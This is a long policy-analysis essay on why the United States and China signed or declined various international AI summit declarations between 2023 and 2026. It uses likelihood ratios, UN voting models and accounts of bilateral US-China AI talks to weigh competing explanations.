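China signed the Bletchley declaration, which acknowledged the risks of catastrophic harm and loss of control, so its refusal to sign in Seoul probably wasn't a denial that these dangers exist. The main additions in Seoul were thresholds, outside evaluations and a role for AI safety institutes. China was apparently willing to agree that frontier AI could be disastrous but not to join this particular plan for measuring the danger. It may have objected to the measuring itself or to who would do it.

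Supporters of the changed-ranking view can fairly reply that the New Delhi declaration had even less on safety than the Paris one. The United States refused to sign the Paris text, which praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on AI safety, then signed the New Delhi text, which did not mention safety at all. DGA Group also reports that the Trusted AI Commons began as an "AI Safety Commons" and changed its name during the negotiations. The US administration may well have wanted the word "safety" removed, since its officials tended to avoid it, but DGA Group refers only to "external pressure" and does not name a country.

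This reply weakens the claim that safety had nothing to do with the American refusal. The administration may have disliked even the small amount of safety language in the Paris text, but that would not mean it opposed safety work. Brookings notes that in April 2025 the administration told federal agencies to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient", so it did not avoid the word entirely.

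The asymmetry is therefore a strong reason not to treat these refusals as proof that the two governments swapped positions, but it doesn't prove that either government's priorities stayed the same. A government can change its views on safety in the same year that it refuses to sign a declaration for some other reason. US policies provide separate evidence of such a change. The claim that China's position changed relies much more on the signatures, so comparing the texts weakens it more.

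### Disagreements about what counts as safety

Some answers in the table are matters of judgement, and the New Delhi text is the hardest to classify. Brookings quoted its sentence about secure and trustworthy AI as a sign that safety still played a part at the summit. *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today, described the declaration as having "a cautious tone on AI safety risks", including misinformation and surveillance. The declaration mentions neither risk, so someone who read only the news report could easily credit the governments with warnings they did not give.

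"Secure" may also be partly a replacement for "safe". Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in the name of its AI institute but kept testing for dangerous abilities, so counting words may understate what the New Delhi text was meant to cover. If "potential security aspects" was meant to include, say, help with biological weapons, a generous reader could change one or two of the answers from "no" to "partly". But the signatories could have named those weapons, as the Seoul ministers did, and they chose much vaguer wording.

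A deeper disagreement is over what safety should mean. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the Paris declaration's shift away from "AI safety" rhetoric focused on existential threats. If safety also includes protection from discrimination, poor working conditions and consumer harm, the declaration has quite a lot about it, and the United States' refusal to support the declaration looks much more like a rejection of safety.

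The narrower definition is better for this dispute, which is about whether the US or China would give up some of its lead to reduce very large dangers from frontier AI. An agreement to study AI's effects on jobs, as in Paris, may be worthwhile, but it is little evidence either way. People can reasonably disagree about individual answers, but it is hard to see how anyone could find more about severe risks in the Paris text than in the Seoul one.

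The safety content of a declaration has to be judged from its wording first, because judging it by who signed risks circular reasoning. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told AFP that the American endorsement of the New Delhi text "tells you what kind of agenda it is", namely one approved by the industry. She may be right about the agenda. But if the American signature is the evidence that the text was weak, that weakness cannot also be used to explain the signature.

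### What the negotiators removed

The published wording can also mislead, because it does not show what governments removed before they agreed on it. *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, MLex, 2025) compares the final Paris statement with an early draft. In the draft, governments "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress" on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul, but in the final text they only noted those commitments. The negotiators also removed a reference to the work of the international network of AI safety institutes.

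The most serious difficulty for the argument from asymmetry is that the Paris text may have contained so little on safety because the United States insisted on that. If so, the Americans would have been rejecting safety during the negotiations, and their refusal to sign the weakened text would hide this. The Times reported, according to RUSI, that the United States had demanded that existential risk be left out, which is some evidence for this explanation.

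The draft leaked to Transformer, dated 30 January, already had the weaker wording on the commitments, so somebody had removed the promise of monitoring by then. The change could have come from Trump's new officials, Biden's officials, the French hosts or another government. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that the European Commission showed drafts to EU member states on 14, 21 and 31 January, and that the version it submitted on 4 February reflected their feedback.

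Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reported that the drafts became less ambitious on human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance as well as on safety, although they gave the UN a prominent role. This looks more like the usual effect of seeking agreement among dozens of countries than a campaign against safety alone. The Times also reported that the Americans wanted no mention of the UN or of AI's environmental impact, yet both were still in the 7 February version. If the story is right, the United States lacked the influence to get everything it wanted in the text.

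There is less evidence about the New Delhi negotiations. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft from 10 February that is nearly identical to the final text. The draft already used the name "Trusted AI Commons", so most of the bargaining over wording must have ended more than a week before the declaration came out. According to Free Malaysia Today, India's government said it delayed publication by a day to attract as many signatories as possible. It evidently did not change the wording during that day. The EU document calls the February draft "revised", and comparing it with the previous version would show how much safety language the negotiators removed.

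The most useful evidence about Paris would be the American comments on each draft. If Trump's officials asked France to remove the promise of monitoring, safety was part of their objection. It probably was not if they offered to accept the monitoring and sign once the UN projects were removed. China's comments on the Seoul drafts would show whether it tried to change the paragraphs on thresholds, asked for the UN to take over work planned for the safety institutes, or proposed no changes. Negotiators' accounts would also help, preferably from several delegations, since each has some reason to blame another for what was left out.

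## How much a signature or a refusal can prove

Until negotiating records come out, outsiders have to judge the two governments largely by what they signed. People who agree on what the texts mean can still disagree about how much they can infer from a signature. A reversal is strong evidence about a government's priorities on the changed-ranking view, but almost no evidence on the positioning view. A small calculation makes this disagreement more precise, because each side must state how often it expects different kinds of government to sign.

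### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio compares how probable an observation is under one explanation with how probable it is under another. A ratio of 1 gives no reason to prefer either explanation. Suppose a safety-first government, meaning one that ranks safety above advantage, would sign a typical summit declaration 90% of the time, and an advantage-first government would sign it 70% of the time. A signature is then about 1.3 times (90/70) as probable from a safety-first government as from an advantage-first one, and a refusal is one third (10/30) as probable.

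These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often either kind of government signs. Both are high because most invited governments sign these declarations, and signing has almost no consequences for them.

A reader can update a prior opinion by multiplying its odds by the ratio for each signature or refusal. Someone who thinks a government is equally likely to be safety-first or advantage-first starts with odds of 1 to 1. After two signatures, the odds are 9/7 × 9/7, or about 1.65 to 1, which is a 62% probability that the government is safety-first. After one signature and one refusal, the odds are 9/7 × 1/3, or 3 to 7, which is a 30% probability.

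In this example, a refusal is much stronger evidence than a signature. One signature raises the probability from 50% to 56%, while one refusal lowers it from 50% to 25%. Both kinds of government usually sign, so a signature does little to show which kind a government is.

### The same record, divided and pooled

The four declarations that both governments could sign fall into two pairs: Bletchley and the Seoul Ministerial Statement in 2023–24, and Paris and New Delhi in 2025–26. The table gives the probability that each government was safety-first, with each column starting from even odds.

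| | 2023–24 | 2025–26 | All four texts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 62% (signed both) | 30% (declined Paris) | 41% |
| China | 30% (declined Seoul) | 62% (signed both) | 41% |
| Either government, if both rankings make refusal equally likely | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first two columns are weak evidence that the governments swapped positions, because each change comes from a single refusal. The United States falls from 62% to 30% and China rises from 30% to 62%, but if the United States had signed in Paris and China had signed in Seoul, both would have been at 62% throughout.

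The third column assumes that each government kept one ranking throughout. Each signed three texts and declined one, so the odds for both are 9/7 × 9/7 × 9/7 × 1/3, or about 0.71 to 1, which is a probability of 41%. The same eight answers therefore make the two governments look like opposites if one divides the record at the end of 2024, and exactly alike if one does not. The change of president is a good reason to divide the US record there, but there is no such reason to divide China's.

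The divided columns also can't show whether a ranking changed, because they allow for a change from the start. A direct test compares how probable the whole record is with and without a change. If the United States went from safety-first to advantage-first, the probability of its four answers is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 17%. If it was advantage-first all along, the probability is about 10%, and if it was safety-first all along, about 7%. The figures for China are the same, except that the change is from advantage-first to safety-first.

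A change in ranking explains either record about 1.7 times as well as the better of the two constant rankings. That is some evidence for a change, but it raises a 50% probability only to 62%. It also overstates the case, because it uses a direction of change chosen after seeing the answers. If we had considered both directions equally likely beforehand, and both constant rankings equally likely too, the ratio would be only about 1.2, which would raise a 50% probability to 55%.

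The multiplication also assumes that each decision was independent given the government's ranking, which is doubtful. The Biden administration had signed at Bletchley six months before Seoul, and its officials may have needed a strong reason not to sign again. If the second signature was nearly automatic, it adds very little evidence to the first.

What a reader concludes from the summits also depends on what they believed beforehand. A person who was already 80% confident that the Trump administration was safety-first would still be at 63% after Paris and New Delhi. Someone who had read its action plan and started at 20% would end at about 10%. They would still disagree strongly, even though both had learned the same thing from the summits.

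### Refusals that have nothing to do with the ranking

On the text-and-forum view, governments refuse because of a text's wording or the institution behind it, so a refusal should be about equally likely under either ranking. Suppose each kind of government would refuse 20% of the time and sign 80% of the time. Every likelihood ratio would then be 1, the probability of each ranking would stay at 50% for both governments in both periods, and the apparent shift would disappear. The result would be the same with a refusal rate of 5% or 40%, as long as both kinds of government had the same rate.

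In a milder version, only the Seoul and Paris texts contained obstacles unrelated to the ranking, and Bletchley and New Delhi keep their original numbers. Each government then has one informative signature in each period, which puts both at 56% throughout. Again neither government shifts, even though half the answers still count as evidence.

A refusal could even be evidence that a government puts safety first. Some campaigners wanted countries to refuse the Paris statement because it was so weak on safety. If 20% of safety-first governments and 10% of advantage-first ones would have refused it, a refusal would double the odds that a government was safety-first. Few people who have heard Vance's speech will believe this of the United States, but they are persuaded by the speech rather than the refusal. This reading is more reasonable for Britain, which said the text did too little on national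 security.

The calculation shows that the dispute depends mostly on how much more likely an advantage-first government was than other governments to refuse the particular text it refused. A refusal is moderately good evidence if such a government was three times as likely to refuse, as in the first example, and no evidence if it was equally likely. The calculation can't show which of these assumptions is right.

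A signature could be far more informative if the declaration required every signatory to delay the release of its most capable model, which no summit text has done. Perhaps 90% of safety-first governments would sign such a declaration, and only 10% of advantage-first ones. A signature would then raise the probability that a government is safety-first from 50% to 90%.

### Two fixed rules that fit every answer

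It is also possible to explain the whole record without either government changing at all. Suppose that the United States declines any text that endorses global governance of AI, in the sense of backing new international institutions or processes for it, and signs the rest. Suppose that China declines any text that sets out specific testing duties for countries with frontier developers, and also signs the rest. ("Duties" is a little strong, since the Seoul ministers only stated intentions.)

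Both rules fit all four cases. Only the Paris statement supported new United Nations projects, and only the Seoul statement set out plans for thresholds and outside evaluations.

Eight correct answers out of eight is a better fit than the changed-ranking view's 90% and 70%, but such rules are easy to write afterwards. Each government declined only one text, so anything unique to that text will explain the refusal. The Paris statement was also the only one with "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title, the only one from a summit hosted by France, and the only one that reached an American president in his first month in office. The Seoul Ministerial Statement was the only one that followed a leaders' text from which the hosts had excluded China. A rule based on any of these facts would fit equally well.

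Four yes-or-no answers can form only sixteen patterns, but a government could have far more than sixteen possible reasons to refuse a declaration. Many different reasons must therefore produce the same pattern.

The changed-ranking view has the same weakness. Each text came up only once, in one set of circumstances, so "the government changed" and "the text changed" predict the same answer. If each of the two governments can hold a different position at each of the four summits, there are eight unknowns. How much each text asks governments to accept is also unknown, which adds four more. Eight yes-or-no answers can't determine twelve unknowns, and it would be hard to determine even far fewer from them.

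The apparent exchange of places between the two governments is also weak evidence of their priorities. If each had declined one of the four texts at random, they would have declined different texts three times out of four. Half the time, one refusal would have fallen in 2023–24 and the other in 2025–26, so chance could easily produce this pattern.

Evidence from outside the summits can favour one rule over another. For the Trump administration, it supports the American rule. AP (2026) reported that the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against a 40-member United Nations scientific panel on AI on 12 February 2026, a week before the date on the New Delhi Declaration. The leaked Paris draft had included a panel of this sort among its projects. So within about ten days the administration opposed a UN institution for AI and appeared on the list of a summit text that created none.

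The rule fits the United States as a country less well. Siddiqui and colleagues note that in 2024, under Biden, the United States led a General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. A government with a settled objection to the United Nations dealing with AI would be unlikely to do that. The more natural conclusion is that the American attitude to the UN's role changed with the president, which four summit declarations alone could not have shown. A defender of the fixed rule could still say that it covers only new institutions, not resolutions.

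### How political scientists use United Nations votes

Researchers who study the United Nations General Assembly have long faced the same problem of telling whether a government's position has changed or only the text it is voting on, though they have far more votes to work with than there are AI summit declarations. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten 2017) estimates each state's position, or "ideal point", from 1946 to 2012 on a single line that reflects its attitude to the US-led international order.

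A simplified version of this kind of model gives each state a position θ for each year. It gives each resolution two cut-points and a weight β, which measures how sharply the resolution divides states along the line. A state's reaction to a resolution is β × θ plus a random term for everything else that might affect the vote. The state votes yes if its reaction is below the lower cut-point, abstains if it is between the two, and votes no if it is above the upper one. The researcher then looks for the positions and cut-points that best fit the actual votes.

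Suppose β is 1 and there is no random term. A state at 0.4 votes yes on a resolution whose lower cut-point is 0.5. The next year it votes no on a different resolution. Perhaps the state has moved to 0.8 and the new resolution has an upper cut-point of 0.7, or perhaps the state is still at 0.4 and the new resolution has an upper cut-point of 0.3. The vote is the same in both cases. Moving every state and every cut-point the same distance along the line would not change any vote.

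The UN's agenda follows events. *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations* (Häge and Hug, 2016) describes how a conflict may lead to a series of resolutions one year and none the next. Two states that disagree about the conflict will seem to move apart and then back together, although neither has changed its mind.

Bailey and his co-authors dealt with this by using the content of resolutions. The General Assembly votes on very similar texts in several sessions, and the model can link those years by keeping the texts' cut-points the same. If a state supports a resolution one year and opposes nearly the same resolution the next, the text cannot explain much of the change, so the state's position has probably changed.

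Other states' votes are a useful check. If one government switches its vote on a repeated resolution while 150 others vote as before, the most likely explanation is something about that government, but if forty governments switch together, it makes sense to look at the text again.

General Assembly votes are also numerous enough to average out accidents, such as a delegation's instructions arriving late. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the committee that handles disarmament took recorded votes on 49 of its 63 drafts in its 2025 session, and delegations requested 160 votes on proposals or parts of them. By contrast, the AI summits have produced four main declarations open to both governments in more than two years.

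Votes on parts of a proposal would be especially useful at the summits, where a signature covers the entire text. With such votes, a state can oppose a paragraph it dislikes and still support the resolution as a whole. In Paris, the United States could presumably have supported the paragraph on trust and safety and opposed the one on the United Nations, if anyone had asked for separate votes.

Governments at the UN also often explain their votes. In its *Explanation of vote* from the same 2025 session, the United States joined the consensus on a resolution about the security of information technology, but dissociated itself from five paragraphs of a related report. It was disappointed that the report kept references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. The administration reportedly disliked similar language in Paris, but here it stated its objection and still joined the resolution,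 which is a reason to doubt that such language alone made it refuse the Paris statement.

### A repeated text on AI

A few UN votes on AI come close to the repeated resolutions that Bailey and colleagues relied on. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed a similar one in 2025. The General Assembly adopted the 2025 text by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. A text with so much support is unlikely to have become much more demanding, so the American vote probably changed because the US position had shifted.

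The resolutions on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a human operator, show a similar difference. *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reports that in the first vote, in 2023, the United States was in favour and China abstained. Computer Weekly's full list of votes against and abstentions also shows China abstaining. By December 2025 the United States had switched to voting against, while China abstained again. Each of these votes had 164 countries in favour.

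These votes are better evidence of a change in the US position than anything in the summit record, because the subject stayed the same and most other governments voted the same way each time. They give no sign that China's position changed, since it abstained both times, though two votes are not many to judge from.

But the resolutions differed. The first one on autonomous weapons asked the UN secretary-general to collect the views of states and others, whereas the 2025 text referred to future negotiations. The 2025 resolution on military AI arranged meetings in Geneva to discuss next steps. A government might accept a request for views but object to a step toward a treaty. These texts also concern military AI, which at least the Paris statement left out, so a change of position on military AI need not mean a change on the subjects of the summit declarations.

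It is also unclear what changed in the US position. The US delegation said that it would reject any UN effort "to assert control over AI" and that the military resolution risked leading to a global governance regime. But it welcomed discussion of the same topic with other countries outside the UN, so it appears to object to the forum. As Klare notes, the vote also fits Trump's call to win a race for global dominance in AI. A repeated text can show that a government's position has changed without showing whether it changed on safety, on the UN, or on both.

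Other votes suggest that opposing a UN text is not reliable evidence that a government puts advantage first. In the same session, Britain and France joined the United States in voting against a resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. In November 2026, a UN committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57 after the United States and the European Union had objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The EU has a binding AI law, so its objection presumably did not come from a dislike of regulation.

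### Why the method does not carry over to the summits

The summit declarations lack the features that make the UN method work. Each host has offered governments a different text. Seoul's declaration came closest to repeating Bletchley's, but China may have objected to what it added. The Paris and New Delhi declarations covered different subjects.

Other governments' signatures reveal little about how demanding each summit text was, because nearly every government signs. At the UN, states can vote yes, abstain or vote no, and how they split shows where a resolution falls along the range of their positions. From a single refusal, like China's in Seoul, an observer cannot tell whether the text was unusually demanding or China was unusually reluctant to sign.

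*Ideal Point Estimation with a Small Number of Votes* (Bailey 2001) adds outside information about the voters, such as their party, to make up for how little a few votes reveal. One could do the same for the summits by adding the president's party, export controls or the action plan. That may be a sensible way to estimate a government's priorities, but with only four answers from each government, nearly all of the estimate would come from the added information rather than from the signatures.

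Another approach is to study which texts states put their names to, as *Estimating ideal points from UN General Assembly sponsorship data* (2022) does with resolutions. Sponsoring a resolution is much more like signing a declaration than voting is. But this approach also needs a long series of texts, because a state's absence from one list of sponsors could mean anything from opposition to lack of interest.

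Even the UN estimates depend on assumptions that not everyone accepts. Häge and Hug point out that using repeated resolutions as bridges between years requires that states disagree along a single dimension, that this dimension stays the same every year, and that a state's position always relates to its vote in the same way. They cite studies of similar methods in the American Congress, which found that these conditions almost never held. In *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, Bailey and Voeten (2018) later examined whether a second dimension was needed.

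A single scale almost certainly can't capture governments' positions on the summit declarations. The Paris text touched on both severe risks and the United Nations, and a government's attitudes to the two are separate. Either could lead it to refuse to sign, and because it gives one answer to the whole text, nobody can work out from that answer how much each attitude contributed.

The General Assembly adopts between half and nine tenths of its resolutions without a vote, depending on the year. Häge and Hug treat these as if every state had voted yes, but admit that a state may go along because of pressure from its peers, promises from a stronger country, or a wish not to look like the loser in the negotiations. They add that any of these can also explain an ordinary yes vote. The same is true of a signature in New Delhi, which is another reason the ratio for signing may be closer to 1 than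 the 90% and 70% in the example imply.

A future host could easily make the record much more informative by offering old texts again. If the host asked the Trump administration to sign the Bletchley passages on catastrophic harm and loss of control, with no mention of the UN, the administration's answer would be better evidence of its view of safety than its answers in Paris and New Delhi combined. The host could offer China the Seoul paragraphs on thresholds, changed so that a body China belonged to did the testing. If China still declined, it would probably be objecting to the thresholds themselves.

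## Whether other declarations and agreements fit the pattern

Four summit declarations are too few to choose between the three views, but the United States and China have responded to other AI proposals since 2023. A view that explains why they signed in New Delhi should also help explain what they did elsewhere. The closest comparison is a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), whose declarations are not binding either. The two governments have also held talks with each other, mostly in 2026.

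### The military AI summits

The Dutch government hosted the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023, almost nine months before Bletchley, with South Korea as co-host. According to the Government of the Netherlands (2023), participants agreed a "call to action" to put the responsible use of military AI higher on the political agenda and to promote work towards it. The call required very little of its signatories, and both the United States and China signed it. But the two countries already preferred different forums. The South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reports that the United States put forward its own framework, while China recommended working through the United Nations.

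The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action". According to *International Guidelines for Military AI*, it calls for armed forces to keep people in control, assess risks carefully, and prevent AI from helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction. More than sixty countries signed it, including the United States, but China and about thirty others did not.

Neither the US nor China signed the "Pathways to Action" from the third summit, which Spain hosted in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, says that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed on the day. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published three weeks later by RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, gives the number as 40. The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña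 Declaration* has since grown to 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Ukraine.

News reports sometimes misstate China's record on the REAIM summits, as they did with the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Dawn reported that around 60 nations, "excluding China", endorsed a blueprint at the first two summits, which conflates the Hague and Seoul summits. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* records that every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia agreed to the 2023 call at The Hague, and RSIS also says that China endorsed it.

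In order of date, the two governments' answers to both series look like this:

| Date | Declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | Signed | Signed |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Signed | Declined |
| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Signed | Declined |
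| February 2025 | Paris statement | Declined | Signed |
| 5 February 2026 | REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | Declined | Declined |
| 19 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Signed | Signed |

### Why so many countries held back in A Coruña

Neither Reuters nor RSIS reports an explanation from Washington or Beijing. But several delegates told Reuters that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS connects these tensions with fears that the United States might annex Greenland and with older disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies.

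The text was also more demanding than the earlier ones. Its 20 principles included affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, testing systems robustly, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

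The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to limit themselves when their adversaries might not. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does best if it stays free while the other accepts limits, so both refuse, although both would be better off if both accepted. Governments in this position want an advantage over their adversaries more than they want shared limits.

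Game theorists also study the stag hunt, in which each side most wants limits on both but refuses them if it expects the other to refuse. Governments in a stag hunt put safety first but may still refuse, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma, so the two refusals in A Coruña can't show which situation the United States and China were in. The difference would matter to a negotiator, because in a stag hunt good evidence that the other side will keep to the limits is enough for an agreement, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side also needs a penalty for cheating.

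### How well the three views explain the military texts

The American record on military AI fits quite well with the view that the United States has changed how it ranks its priorities. It signed REAIM summit declarations twice under Biden and declined under Trump. Its reversal on the UN's military AI resolutions looks similar. RSIS notes that the Netherlands and South Korea, which started the REAIM summits, sponsored both resolutions, so the United States changed its position on much the same ideas in both forums.

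China declined to sign the military AI texts in both Seoul and A Coruña, which fits poorly with the view that it had come to care more about shared safety by 2025. If it had, it should have been readier to sign in A Coruña than in Seoul. China's priorities may have changed only for civilian AI, since a government may well want safe chatbots and an unrestricted army. But then the only evidence of the change is in the Paris and New Delhi texts, which required almost nothing of China on severe risks.

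The signatures at the two summits of February 2026 are also hard to explain by priorities alone. Neither government signed in A Coruña, but both signed a declaration in New Delhi two weeks later. Washington and Beijing are very unlikely to have both changed how they rank safety in that time, so the subject, the wording or the host probably made the difference.

A precise version of the text-and-forum view explains this less well than the general view seems to. Under the fixed rule suggested earlier, the United States declines texts that back new international institutions or processes and signs the rest. RSIS reports that the A Coruña text left out a permanent dialogue mechanism and a central network of experts, which a commission set up under REAIM had recommended. By that rule, the United States should have signed, but it didn't.

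The rule that China declines texts with specific testing duties fits all three military texts if it covers armed forces as well as AI companies. But one could make the American rule fit in the same way, by adding that the United States also declines limits on its military, or declines texts from European hosts during a dispute with Europe. Each addition is plausible but makes the rule less predictive.

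A Coruña is easy to explain on the positioning view. Fewer than half of the governments present signed on the day, so signing brought little prestige and declining caused no embarrassment. In New Delhi, by contrast, nearly everyone signed. The view also explains China's refusal of the REAIM blueprint in 2024 better than its refusal of the Seoul Ministerial Statement a few months earlier, because about thirty other governments declined the blueprint, whereas China was the only participant missing from the ministers' list.

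A refusal is weaker evidence when many other governments also refuse. The earlier calculation used signing rates of 90% and 70%, which suit summits where almost everybody signs. In A Coruña, the 45 signatures equalled only 53% of the number of governments that attended. If the two rates there were 60% and 45%, a refusal would lower the probability that a government is safety-first from 50% to 42%, compared with 25% in the earlier calculation.

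### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have also discussed AI risks with each other, and their envoys first met to do so in Geneva in May 2024. Eight days later, China declined to sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement. China was evidently willing to discuss AI risks with its main rival while staying out of a wider plan to measure them.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following year, the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. The change of president might explain the difference for the United States, but China had the same leader both times. China accepted the general principle in a bilateral statement but did not support the UN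 resolution, perhaps because the resolution asked for more. RSIS thinks nuclear powers do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals.

Trump's administration held no official AI dialogue with China in its first year and a half. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should start one, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks, reportedly planned for September, as the first of their kind under Trump.

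Officials held that meeting in the United States in September, as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the talks "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Trade talks are a slightly odd setting for a safety dialogue, because each side can easily use one subject to bargain over another.

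Xi then spent three days in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the leaders' talks ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The next day, 26 September, both governments published more substantial statements. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two countries agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November.

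On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week later, it was still unclear how serious an incident had to be to warrant an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

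### Whether the November dialogue took place

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session on AI. Neither the Chinese account of the meeting nor the Reuters report of the interview Bessent gave when he returned mentions one.

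The main result Bessent claimed was that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He is quoted in the Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and counted this among the major achievements of the trip.

Later in the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under that version, a general could approve an operation and leave the software to choose each target, and smaller operations might need no human at all. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

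### What each government said about the same meetings

The two governments have described their meetings differently. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts of the Beijing summit in May and found that Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine. She also found that they meant different things by "stability", and called the result a "mutually useful ambiguity".

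In September, the US and China used different names for their new talks. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), published the same day, refers only to a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The two accounts agreed on the substance, since both included the dialogue and the incident channel.

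The US and Chinese accounts agreed less in November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It doesn't mention military decisions. Xinhua reports this as a general wish of Xi's, whereas Bessent presented it as an achievement of both leaders.

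Governments often leave things out of these accounts, so the omission does not mean that Bessent was wrong. The leaders may have agreed, and China may have preferred not to publicise a promise about its armed forces. Or Trump and Xi may each have said something about human control, which Bessent took as an agreement. Until China confirms an agreement, Bessent's statement is good evidence of what the American government wanted to announce but much weaker evidence of what China accepted.

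Trump's remarks at the APEC meeting in Shenzhen were less cooperative than Bessent's. He opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, although he also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that China's foreign ministry recorded him calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", without describing any specific safety mechanism.

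### Rejecting global governance while talking to China

Of the three views, the text-and-forum view explains this combination most easily. Kratsios's complaints about global governance hardly apply to a conversation between two governments, which either side can end at any time. If the administration had objected to discussing AI risks with other countries at all, it would have had no reason to start with China.

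Comparing A Coruña with Shenzhen supports the same conclusion. At A Coruña in February, both governments declined to endorse a text that affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. At Shenzhen in November, if Bessent is right, their leaders agreed on something similar. The comparison is imperfect, because attitudes may have changed in those nine months and the February text also asked governments to share information about their oversight. Still, both governments were apparently more willing to endorse human control in a short understanding with each other than in a list of 20 principles with dozens of other countries.

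The talks are also consistent with the changed-ranking view, because the United States has not offered to give up any of its lead. The Straits Times reports that when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent said in November that American companies had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

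But Biden's administration also talked to China about AI while restricting its access to chips. Biden's and Trump's dealings with China on AI look more alike than their responses to summit declarations, which suggests that American priorities did not change completely in 2025. However, Biden's officials do not seem to have shared Trump's dislike of guardrails.

The positioning view explains the publicity around the talks better than it explains the talks themselves. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports analysts' view that Trump had gained little from his three meetings with Xi that year, while Xi had strengthened his global position. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries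 in Shanghai in July, when it also launched its own AI organisation.

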